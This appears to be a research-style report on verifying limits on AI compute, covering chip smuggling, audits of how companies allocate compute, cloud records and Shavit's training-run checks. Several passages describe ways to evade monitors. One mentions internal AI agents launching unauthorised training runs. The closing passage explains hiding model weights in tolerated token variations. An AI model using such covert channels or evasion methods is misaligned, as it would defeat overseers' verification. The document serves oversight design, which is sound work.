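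That calculation somewhat overstates the verifier's chances. Finding one site doesn't expose the rest unless inspectors can link them, and MIRI acknowledges that an evader can disguise the traffic between them. Twenty inspections a year would cover only 0.2 per cent of 10,000 sites. But one technician may have visited dozens of sites. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, and considers it highly unlikely that all would stay secret.

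These estimates extrapolate from small experiments and could be wrong in either direction. Large networks may waste more compute than the experiments suggest, or new methods may cut the waste. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) agrees that the memory limit makes evasion expensive and complicated but not impossible. It also notes that every cluster-reporting rule proposed or enacted so far has the same gap, because it measures size by computing power alone.

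If the memory limit proved too weak, governments could lower the size below which clusters need no monitoring. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chip tracking would then become harder and more intrusive. It also suggests leaving the search to intelligence agencies or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent evader might hide these patterns.

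### US export controls as a test

The US export controls on China, which began in 2022, are the largest attempt so far to limit someone's supply of AI chips. The Biden administration also planned to cap the number of chips that various countries could buy, but the Trump administration unwound that plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Governments have therefore tried keeping certain chips from certain buyers, but they have not tested a national quota.

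Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. MIRI's treaty report puts the total at 100,000 to 1 million H100s but doesn't explain how it got that range. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entering China in three months. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 chips, or about 130,000 a year at the same rate. Smugglers probably charge more than the list price, which would mean fewer chips. But the newspaper counted only the chips it could trace, so the true number could be much higher.

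Nvidia has described the diversion found so far as insignificant and as a drop in the ocean next to the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and its comparison counts only the smuggling that has been discovered, which is a minimum for the total.

Prosecutions give another minimum for the number of smuggled chips. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. If the allegations in the second case are true and the chips were worth $2 billion,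 the case involved the equivalent of about 64,000 H100s. Only a few cases of that size would add up to the lower end of MIRI's range.

Smugglers usually start with a legal export. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips lawfully, then relabels them and ships them to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The seller's records would look correct because the first buyer was allowed to buy the chips.

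#### Boxes that nobody opened

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers and they sell finished machines to data centres and cloud companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips reached China through "our customers' customers' customer".

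Much of the Senate Banking Committee's hearing with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of sending Nvidia chips to China. Huang said that servers often sit in their boxes for weeks or months before being installed. Megaspeed wouldn't let visiting Nvidia staff inspect some of the boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that chips Huang said he had counted were now reportedly turning up in China, including at a data centre project in Shanghai (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

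Whatever the investigators conclude about Megaspeed, the visit shows how a count can fail. A sealed box might hold eight chips or none, and a location check wouldn't reveal which, because a chip without power can't respond. Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector, because Megaspeed was buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips and Huang had not told Nvidia's board about a personal relationship with one of Megaspeed's executives. The US Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Huang said he first learned in 2025 that the company might be diverting chips.

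#### Chips just under the line

Some of China's supply was legal. The 2022 rules restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the processing power. When the US dropped connection speed as a criterion in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of an H100's computing speed but runs finished models well. Each time, regulators had to write a new rule to restrict a chip designed to comply with the old one.

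US policy has also raised the limit on how powerful exported chips can be. The Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, with 25 per cent going to the US government. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one threshold of power and ban them from selling chips above a higher threshold to countries of concern. Chip designers could then design chips to stay under either threshold.

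An inventory in H100-equivalents mostly avoids this problem, because it adds up the computing power of all chips instead of checking each one against a limit. Seven H20s count as about one H100. The gap that MIRI closed in April shows that even this measure can miss something important.

#### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A chip used this way passes every location check because it is where its owner says it is. A register must therefore list who rents the chips as well as who owns them, and someone has to check what the known chips are being used for.

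Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that a November 2026 Commerce Department rule took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies' access to clusters that could train advanced models. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and further restrict remote access.

#### The Chip Security Act

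The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Infobae, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chips. Infobae also relays the view that signals are the hardest of these to evade, and a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that they are the cheapest.

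A sworn declaration adds little, because a smuggler's customer will readily sign one. If most companies chose that option, the law would create more paperwork without locating many more chips. The signals would show where a chip is but could not disable it. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, plans a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect.

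The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the requirements in March 2026 as new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply, though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Nvidia's later conduct supports it to some extent. In the week of the hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. But Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling on its own, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

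By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final version of the annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for about half a century but had not yet voted on this one, so the Act's effect on smuggling is still unknown.

### Did the controls work anyway?

Export controls can limit a country's computing power even if some chips are smuggled in. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in their dataset of large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose theirs, so the true gap may be smaller. American companies also spend far more on data centres, so some of the gap would exist without any controls. But a fivefold difference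 is hard to explain by undercounting alone. The smuggling also suggests that the controls restrict supply, since buyers wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could easily get in other ways.

Approved sales may supply China with more chips than smuggling does. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to the China region in the three months to October 2026, more than twice the amount that the Financial Times traced through smugglers in the three months it studied. Warren said Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China in total, which would match the top of MIRI's range for smuggled chips. The government could have tightened the limit by approving fewer sales.

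The controls seem to have limited Chinese developers' compute fairly well, but to have had less effect on what those developers can do. MIRI estimated in 2025 that if the US alone stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chinese developers can use published methods and distil American models, so their capabilities seem to depend only loosely on their compute.

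### How a treaty with consenting parties would differ

China never agreed to the export controls. The US can't inspect Chinese data centres, so it has to rely on sellers and on the countries through which the chips pass. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, China and the US would both open their registers, sales records and chip plants to inspectors, and a company in Megaspeed's position would have to open the boxes for them.

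Consent also changes who has a reason to hide chips. The export controls deny China the best chips for any purpose, so a Chinese hospital or bank has as much reason to buy smuggled ones as an AI developer does. A treaty like MIRI's would let its members buy chips and run existing models on them under supervision. Most owners would then gain nothing by hiding theirs, so a hidden cluster would be much stronger evidence of a forbidden project. Owners of smuggled chips might still be afraid to declare them. MIRI proposes that governments offer to buy chips or pay owners to move them into monitored facilities. This would probably work better if governments also promised not to prosecute owners for how they got the chips.

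The export controls may make a later treaty easier or harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart note that the controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part. But trade groups argue that tighter controls would give Chinese suppliers more of the world market. If so, American sales records would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips.

Inspectors under a treaty would also have to catch cheating by governments, which are more capable of hiding chips than smugglers are. Smugglers are private groups that have to avoid the police in several countries. A government that signed in bad faith could use its own police, customs service and military sites to hide chips, and could punish anyone who revealed them.

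It would also have much less room for error. The export controls can let through 100,000 chips and still leave China far behind the United States, but an evader who gathered 1 per cent of those chips in one undeclared building would reach a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. That is 1,000 chips, roughly the size below which MIRI is no longer sure that inspectors could find a site.

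## Auditing how a cooperating company uses its compute

Once inspectors know how many chips a company has, they know how much computation it could have done in a given period. They need the company's own records to learn what computation it did. A cooperating company lets inspectors see those records, either voluntarily or because a law requires it, though it may still want the figures to look good.

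Dean and Larsen's November 2026 proposal describes how a cooperating company could produce the verified compute allocation disclosures (VCADs) that Lifland recommends. The company logs all its work, converts its chips to a common unit, classifies the work, estimates idle capacity and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor then checks it.

### Logging every job

A workload is anything that occupies chips, such as a training run or a customer's session. Each workload has a database entry that lists its GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time it ran. The rest of the entry depends on the kind of workload.

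| Workload | Who answers for it | What else goes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets, links to the jobs and AI agents it started, and a link to any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript if stored, and whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An internal access key | Model, number of tokens, transcript if stored, and links to any AI R&D jobs it launched |
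| Monitoring for misuse | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript if stored, and a link to the workload it monitors |

The links let an auditor compare entries. In Dean and Larsen's sample database, a misuse classifier reads 41 million tokens, and a customer's job also has 41 million. The two numbers should agree if the classifier was monitoring that job. Another entry, an R&D job with a script called evals.py and a dataset called rl-envs-v2, could be a test of a model or reinforcement learning, and the auditor would have to read the code to find out which.

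Companies already track some of this because compute is scarce. According to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, Google cut the compute of a team led by the AI researcher Noam Shazeer in favour of another project, and he soon left for OpenAI. A company that rations chips between teams must know roughly how many each team uses. A VCAD adds the purpose of each job, which the company may not know.

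The log would also help the company supervise its own AI. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers detect internal AI agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting training runs without permission. If the log links every job to the agent that started it, staff can trace an unexplained run to its source.

### From GPU-hours to percentages

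The chips in the sample database come from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so the company has to convert them to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result substantially. Suppose a company uses 30,000 new chips for capabilities R&D and 100,000 H100s for everything else. If each new chip counts as two H100s, capabilities R&D takes 60,000 of 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 37.5 per cent. If each counts as three, the share is 47 per cent. A chip's advantage over an H100 can differ between training and inference, so the company might be able to defend either ratio, and it would prefer the lower one. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let readers recalculate the share. A regulator could also fix the ratios in advance.

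Next, AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, using definitions like those discussed earlier. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including standby spares, broken machines and new racks it hasn't started using.

The table gives the full breakdown of Dean and Larsen's hypothetical example, applied to a company with a million H100-equivalents, before and after the company starts pacing. Two weeks have 336 hours, so the company has 336 million GPU-hours to account for.

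| Use | Without pacing | Million GPU-hours | With pacing | Million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 215 | 19% | 64 |
| Customer conversations later trained on | 2% | 7 | 1% | 3 |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 64 | 51% | 171 |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 13 | 11% | 37 |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 13 | 11% | 37 |
| Idle | 7% | 24 | 7% | 24 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **336** | **100%** | **336** |

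In Dean and Larsen's pacing example, the 20 per cent total for capabilities consists of 19 per cent for capabilities R&D and 1 per cent for customer conversations used in training. Including that 1 per cent also brings the table's total to 100 per cent.

The company's capabilities work falls from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute, or from 222 to 67 million GPU-hours. It keeps all its chips and reallocates most of the freed GPU-hours to customers. The compute used by the classifiers grows almost in proportion to the service they monitor, as an auditor would expect. Even after this reduction, the company would exceed the 15 per cent cap that Dean and Larsen suggest, and would have to move another 17 million GPU-hours out of capabilities work to meet it.

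The total GPU-hours in the log have to match the inventory. If the company left a job of 10 million GPU-hours out of the log, the entries would add up to 326 million instead of 336 million, and the auditor would ask about the difference. The company would then have to hide the job somewhere else.

A company could hide training by reporting the chips it used as idle. If 24 million H100-hours reported as idle every two weeks were actually used at 40 per cent utilisation, they would provide about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. To prevent this, the company could list which chips were idle and when, and the auditor could compare the list with power readings, since an idle chip draws much less power than a working one.

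The company could also exaggerate the hours it spent on customers. Suppose its log shows 174 million hours and 120 trillion tokens for customers, and the auditor finds by testing the model that one GPU-hour produces a million tokens. The tokens then account for only 120 million hours. Some of the remaining hours could be capacity kept ready for busy times, but the 54 million hours are 16 per cent of all the company's compute, which is more than an entire 15 per cent cap.

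A company that leaves both the job and the chips out of its records still passes all these tests.

### What the company publishes

The published report would give the percentages, explain how the company and the auditor reached them, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and estimate the error rate. It would also describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30. Dean and Larsen would initially put the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a channel with real liability, such as financial filings.

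The length of the reporting period affects how strict a cap is. If a 15 per cent cap applied to the yearly average, a company could use all its chips for capabilities R&D for almost eight weeks and none for the rest of the year. A cap on each two-week period prevents this but also makes it harder to schedule a large training run that needs most of the chips for a month.

Publication alone would convince few outsiders. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21 per cent of them from the material released with them. A published percentage of compute would be at least as hard for outsiders to check, because the evidence is in the company's logs.

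Dean and Larsen expect even a weakly audited report to have some effect. Before signing it, a chief executive and board would want to be sure it was true, so they would probably order checks of their own. Those checks could uncover staff hiding work from the company's leaders, but they wouldn't help if the leaders themselves were lying.

### What a sample of 30 projects can prove

Dean and Larsen would draw projects at random in proportion to the compute each used. For example, the auditor could number every GPU-hour in the category, draw 30 numbers, and review the project that each hour belongs to. A project that used 10 per cent of the hours would have a 96 per cent chance of being reviewed, while one that used 0.1 per cent would have a 3 per cent chance. The auditor would therefore spend most of their effort on large projects.

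If a fraction p of the hours in the category has the wrong label, the chance that all 30 draws have the right one is

(1 − p)³⁰.

This is 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095. So an auditor who reviews 30 draws and finds every label correct can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 10 per cent of the category is mislabelled. The auditor will often miss smaller amounts. If 5 per cent of the hours are mislabelled, the chance that none of them appears in the 30 draws is 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21.

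| Draws, all correctly labelled | Most that could be mislabelled, with 95% confidence | Chance of missing 5% mislabelling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost zero |

In the pacing example, non-capabilities R&D takes 11 per cent of compute. A sample of 30 is good enough for that category, because the 9.5 per cent of it that could still be mislabelled is only about 1 per cent of all compute. But if the 30 draws came from everything outside capabilities, which is 80 per cent of compute, mislabelled work could still make up 7.6 per cent of the total. It would be better to sample each large category separately, including service to customers.

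Repeating the sample every two weeks helps too. If 5 per cent of the category stayed mislabelled, the chance of missing it three times in a row would be about 1 per cent.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every wrong label they see. If they recognise only half, 30 clean results rule out mislabelling only above 19 per cent, and a 5 per cent share goes undetected almost half the time. Repeating the review every two weeks doesn't help if reviewers make the same mistake about the same project each time. An auditor could measure how often reviewers recognise wrong labels by giving them some old projects whose effect on capabilities is already known. If they recognised three-quarters of the capabilities projects among these, the 9.5 per cent limit would become about 13 per cent.

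The calculation also requires a complete log with correct hours, since the auditor can't draw a job that isn't there. The auditor has to make the draw, and the company must not be able to edit the records afterwards. If a company divided a forbidden project into many harmless-looking pieces, the auditor would still draw pieces of it as often as before, but each reviewer would see only a fragment. The links between jobs would help the reviewer reconstruct the project.

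### Outside compute and wrong labels

Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic method robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They claim that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown. If capabilities R&D is capped at 15 per cent of total compute, each 1 per cent of the total that the auditor misses could let a company do a fifteenth more capabilities R&D than the rule allows.

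The two evasions that most worry Dean and Larsen are using compute outside the logs and misclassifying capabilities work. Neither requires anyone to lie outright. A manager who is running out of allowance might pay a contractor to generate training data on the contractor's chips. A researcher might describe a project by its safety benefits because safety projects get approved. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company does neither, so that a company that does either has made a false statement.

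An auditor can start looking for outside compute by checking what the company pays for. Invoices, contracts and bank payments should show every supplier of chips, every contractor that does AI work, and every other AI company whose models the staff use. The list may be long. Hindustan Times describes a firm that searches the world for spare computing power to rent to AI companies, and that found one set of AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop. Payment records won't show chips that an investor or business partner provides for free.

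The auditor can then look for anything the company received from outside work, since that work helps the company only if its staff receive something from it, such as a trained model, a dataset or some code. The R&D entries list the code and datasets behind each job, so the auditor can ask where each one came from. The auditor can't trace ideas shared in conversation this way, because they leave no such record.

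Tracing results backwards also helps auditors find mislabelled jobs. The auditor picks a newly trained model, lists the datasets, code and methods that went into it, and finds the jobs that produced them. If the company had logged one of those jobs as a safety evaluation, but it produced a dataset used to train the model, the label was either wrong from the start or became wrong when the dataset was used for training. Random sampling could easily miss that job if it was small. However, the auditor can only do this check after the model has been trained.

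### Cloud providers as a second source

The methods described so far rely on records that the company keeps about itself. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which keep their own records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that these providers keep records for regulators and help verify what their customers do, somewhat as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules.

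Suppose a company's log covers 90 million GPU-hours on one provider's chips over two weeks, including idle time, but the provider billed the company for 100 million. Ten million hours are missing from the log. The auditor can discover this without access to the company's code, and the company can't hide the gap by changing its own database.

Providers also have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this data is likely to let providers estimate how much compute a workload used and tell large-scale training from inference. Providers can't currently tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data. So a provider could confirm that a job took 5 million GPU-hours and looked like training, but not that it was safety research. Heim and colleagues also warn that methods for classifying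 workloads still need to become harder to evade.

Reinforcement learning makes the distinction between training and inference less useful, because the model uses inference to generate its attempts at each training task. In the pacing example, the provider should see a large shift from R&D to serving customers, but a company could produce some of the same pattern by running more reinforcement learning. Network traffic might help tell the two apart, because answers to customers leave the data centre, while attempts made during training can stay inside it.

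*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying only totals, such as the division between training and inference, would not be sufficient for agreements between rival states. The provider's totals are more useful when auditing a cooperating company, because the auditor can compare them with a detailed log.

When a company rents compute from several providers, each has only part of the record, so someone has to combine the records and check whether different account names belong to the same customer. US regulators have begun to require something similar for a different purpose. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Anyone supplying chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the data centre gives Chinese companies access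 to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. The rule considers a customer's ultimate parent company and also covers intermediaries that knowingly serve Chinese firms. Officials can treat a data centre that won't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will fully enforce the rule, but the same questions about customers and their parent companies would help an auditor find an AI developer's rented chips.

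Cloud records are a weaker check on companies that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover these internal providers too, but the records would still come from the company under audit. For chips that a company owns, the auditor would instead need delivery records from the manufacturer and readings from the electricity supplier. Separate cloud providers may not be neutral either. Amazon and Google, for instance, are both suppliers and partners of Anthropic, and could lose a very large customer by reporting it.

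### Why nearly every form of pacing needs these accounts

Lifland argues that companies and governments need verified accounts of compute for almost any way of slowing AI development short of switching off the chips. A rule that slows development must either restrict an input or require a safeguard. A rule that requires a safeguard also needs a consequence for companies that haven't met the requirement, usually that they stop some training or research until they have. A company can break either kind of rule on chips that nobody is monitoring, so the verifier has to know about all the chips and what they are being used for.

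A rule might allow developers to use only older models for AI research. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes an essay in which Amodei urged Congress to bar developers for 60 to 90 days from using their frontier models to train new ones. Although the rule doesn't mention compute, an auditor checking it would have to find every internal workload that used a recent model and see whether it led to research. The internal inference entries in Dean and Larsen's log contain both pieces of information. The auditor would also have to check that nobody was doing the research through an ordinary customer account or with another company's model.

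The same applies to a safeguard such as keeping a model's reasoning in readable text. A company could comply on the chips it shows the auditor and train a model with unreadable reasoning on its other chips. A limit on pretraining loss has the same problem, since an auditor can measure the loss only of models the company has disclosed.

Lifland says he has medium confidence in these arguments, and his conclusion depends on what the rule is meant to do. A rule that only delays public release needs no account of compute, because everyone can see when a model comes out. But such a rule doesn't slow development inside the company, so it isn't pacing in his sense. A complete pause would also be simpler to audit than a cap. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a pause could be enforced by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, so the auditor wouldn't have to separate safety research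 from capabilities research.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wants to pace AI development but would rather block companies from using new models internally than cap their compute. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) judges caps to be about as good as delays on internal use, or slightly better. It judges a combination to be best, because a cap slows progress immediately and a delay has more effect over time. Auditing either measure requires much the same records, so a government could start setting up the audits before choosing between them.

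### Cost, secrecy and privacy

The reviewers would cost little compared with the chips. Reviewing 30 projects every two weeks means 780 reviews a year, which would take about seven people at two working days per review. A sample of 300 would take about 70 people. A million H100s at $2 an hour each cost $17.5 billion a year. If the logging system slowed the chips by 1 per cent, the loss would be $175 million a year, far more than the salaries of seven reviewers. A company therefore has better reason to object to a badly designed logging system than to the audit itself.

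Pacing may cost more than checking it, though the company can sell the compute it frees. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that renting an Nvidia Blackwell chip cost $4.08 an hour in April 2026, up 48 per cent in two months, and that Anthropic was losing business customers because of outages. But prices would probably fall if every large developer moved half its compute to customers at once. Pacing would also reduce the US lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months and concludes that restricting American companies' inputs would use up part of it, but probably not all.

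Dean and Larsen expect their cap to provide an extra year, but they think this would most likely be too little time to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to introduce a more durable policy.

**Secrecy** is a stronger objection. If a company's share of compute for R&D jumped from 40 to 65 per cent, competitors would guess that it had begun a large training run. Descriptions of 30 projects could reveal what its researchers are working on, and details of a misuse classifier could help people get around it. Lifland says public disclosure is desirable but only the auditor's check is necessary. The company could therefore publish rounded figures a few months late, while the auditor sees the exact ones immediately. But competitors would then have less assurance that the company is pacing now, and Dean and Larsen hope that such assurance will persuade others to pace too.

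The logs are also an attractive target for thieves because they show where a company keeps the code and data for its most important work. Auditors could reduce this risk by using the company's computers on its premises and taking away only their conclusions.

The log contains customers' account details and, where the company stores them, their conversations. An auditor can do much of the audit without reading either. Bills and payments show whether a customer is real, and token counts show roughly how much compute the customer used. A program can check whether the company trained on a conversation by searching the training data for matching text, and show the auditor only the matches.

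Customers whose conversations the company does not store are harder to audit. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to insist on this arrangement, but the company could also set up a front customer and run AI research through its account, and the auditor would see only a token count. Banning such accounts would hurt honest customers, so the auditor could instead check who owns the largest of these customers, who pays their bills, and whether any of their output returns to the company.

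## Checking use between parties that do not trust each other

An auditor at a cooperating company starts from the company's own logs. Such logs are weak evidence between rival states, because a government that wants to cheat can order its companies to falsify them. The inspected state also has reason to distrust the inspector, who could use full access to its computers to steal models, training data and military secrets. Both sides will accept a check only if it exposes false claims and gives the verifier very little other information.

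Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared work ran as declared and confirming that nothing else ran. Undeclared work might run on hidden chips, which inspectors have to find by other means, or on registered chips whose owner claims they were idle or running something harmless.

### Shavit's scheme for training runs

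The scheme that Shavit proposed in 2023 addresses the first task for large training runs, and it starts on the chip. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a piece of the weights and updates it throughout training. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the work, copy that piece into the developer's storage and compute a hash of it. A hash is a short code that anyone with the file can recompute, but in practice nobody can make a different file with the same code. The chip would store the hash or send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next copy was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

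The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run. It contains the training data in order of use, the settings, and full copies of the weights, called checkpoints, saved at regular intervals. Even part of a large model contains millions or billions of weights, which depend on all the data and settings used up to that point in the run. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that a developer who had trained a forbidden model would find it very hard to write a false transcript of permitted training that would produce the same weights.

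Inspectors then pick chips at random. They visit the data centre, or the owner ships the servers to a neutral site. They match each chip's serial number to the register, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the developer has to produce the weights and a transcript of the training that led to them. A developer who can't produce a transcript fails the inspection. The inspectors recompute parts of the transcript. If the results match, they use the transcript to determine how much compute the run used and whether the data and methods were allowed.

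Suppose a developer owns C chips, each capable of a FLOP per day, and the rule forbids runs above H FLOP. The run lasts T days, each chip saves f snapshots a day on average, and inspectors come every Tₘ days. To catch the run with probability p, they must inspect s chips on each visit, where

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−fTₘ)))] × Tₘ/T.

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The term 1 − e^(−fTₘ) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot between visits. Multiplying these two probabilities gives the chance that one inspected chip provides evidence, and the logarithms convert this into the number of chips to inspect.

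Take 100,000 H100s, a limit of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, monthly visits, a 30-day run and one snapshot per chip every ten days. At full speed an H100 does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 per cent of the total. Each has a 95 per cent chance of holding a snapshot, so one inspected chip provides evidence 3.6 per cent of the time. Inspecting 63 chips a month catches the run with 90 per cent probability. That is about 760 chips a year. (Shavit's own table, which uses a slight simplification, has 771.)

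A lower limit requires many more inspections, because a run that breaks it can use fewer chips. The same developer would face about 7,600 inspections a year if the limit were the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. Spreading the run over more months barely helps a developer avoid detection, since inspectors then have more chances to pick each chip. But snapshots from the first H FLOP do not prove a breach, because the developer might have stopped there. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to runs of at least twice the limit.

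Several companies could also pool their chips for one run, each contributing too few for inspectors to notice. To address this, Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as one stock. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

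The scheme has gaps that more inspectors wouldn't close. AI chips run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish these from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. An owner with unlimited physical access can also defeat a chip's security, so inspectors have to check for physical damage.

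### Can a developer forge the record?

Inspectors can't repeat a whole training run, because that would cost as much as the original. Shavit builds instead on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 so that a model's creator could prove ownership. The verifier chooses some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, k training steps apart. Starting from the earlier checkpoint Wᵢ, the verifier trains on the recorded data for k steps and gets W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The pair passes if

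‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖₂ < ε.

The left side measures the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones, and ε is the largest difference that the verifier will attribute to hardware noise. If a run has 1,000 such stretches and the verifier recomputes 60, the check uses 6 per cent of the original compute. Published research has since shown that people can forge such proofs.

A treaty would need a stronger method than proof-of-learning. Proof-of-learning is meant to stop someone who falsely claims to own a model and has its finished weights and training data, but doesn't know the order in which training used the data. A cheating developer has the true training transcript and can alter it. A state might also use more compute to forge a transcript than the original run used. Shavit calls a method that could withstand such attacks a proof of training transcript, and leaves open the problem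 of finding a secure one.

He suggests ways to make forgery harder. Developers would have to generate each model's starting weights from a known random-number formula, so that they couldn't declare one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. They could also record a hash of the training data and settings before the run starts, when nobody can know which weights a snapshot will capture. It isn't clear how to extend this to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during the run. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a forger has to guess what they will check.

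### Why honest recomputation can give a different answer

Chips round results after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total. With numbers rounded to three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. An AI chip does huge numbers of additions in parallel, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software, how many chips share the model, and how many requests they process together. In training, the small differences accumulate until two runs diverge, even if no one cheated. In inference, a difference can change one token and therefore all the text after it.

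A verifier who tolerates these differences lets a cheater hide information in them. Suppose one token in a hundred has two values that would both pass. The operator of a service that produces 120 trillion tokens could choose between the two values to smuggle out 1.2 trillion bits, enough for the weights of a 75-billion-parameter model. The differences can also cause disputes, because two honest inspectors with different chips might disagree about whether a record is genuine.

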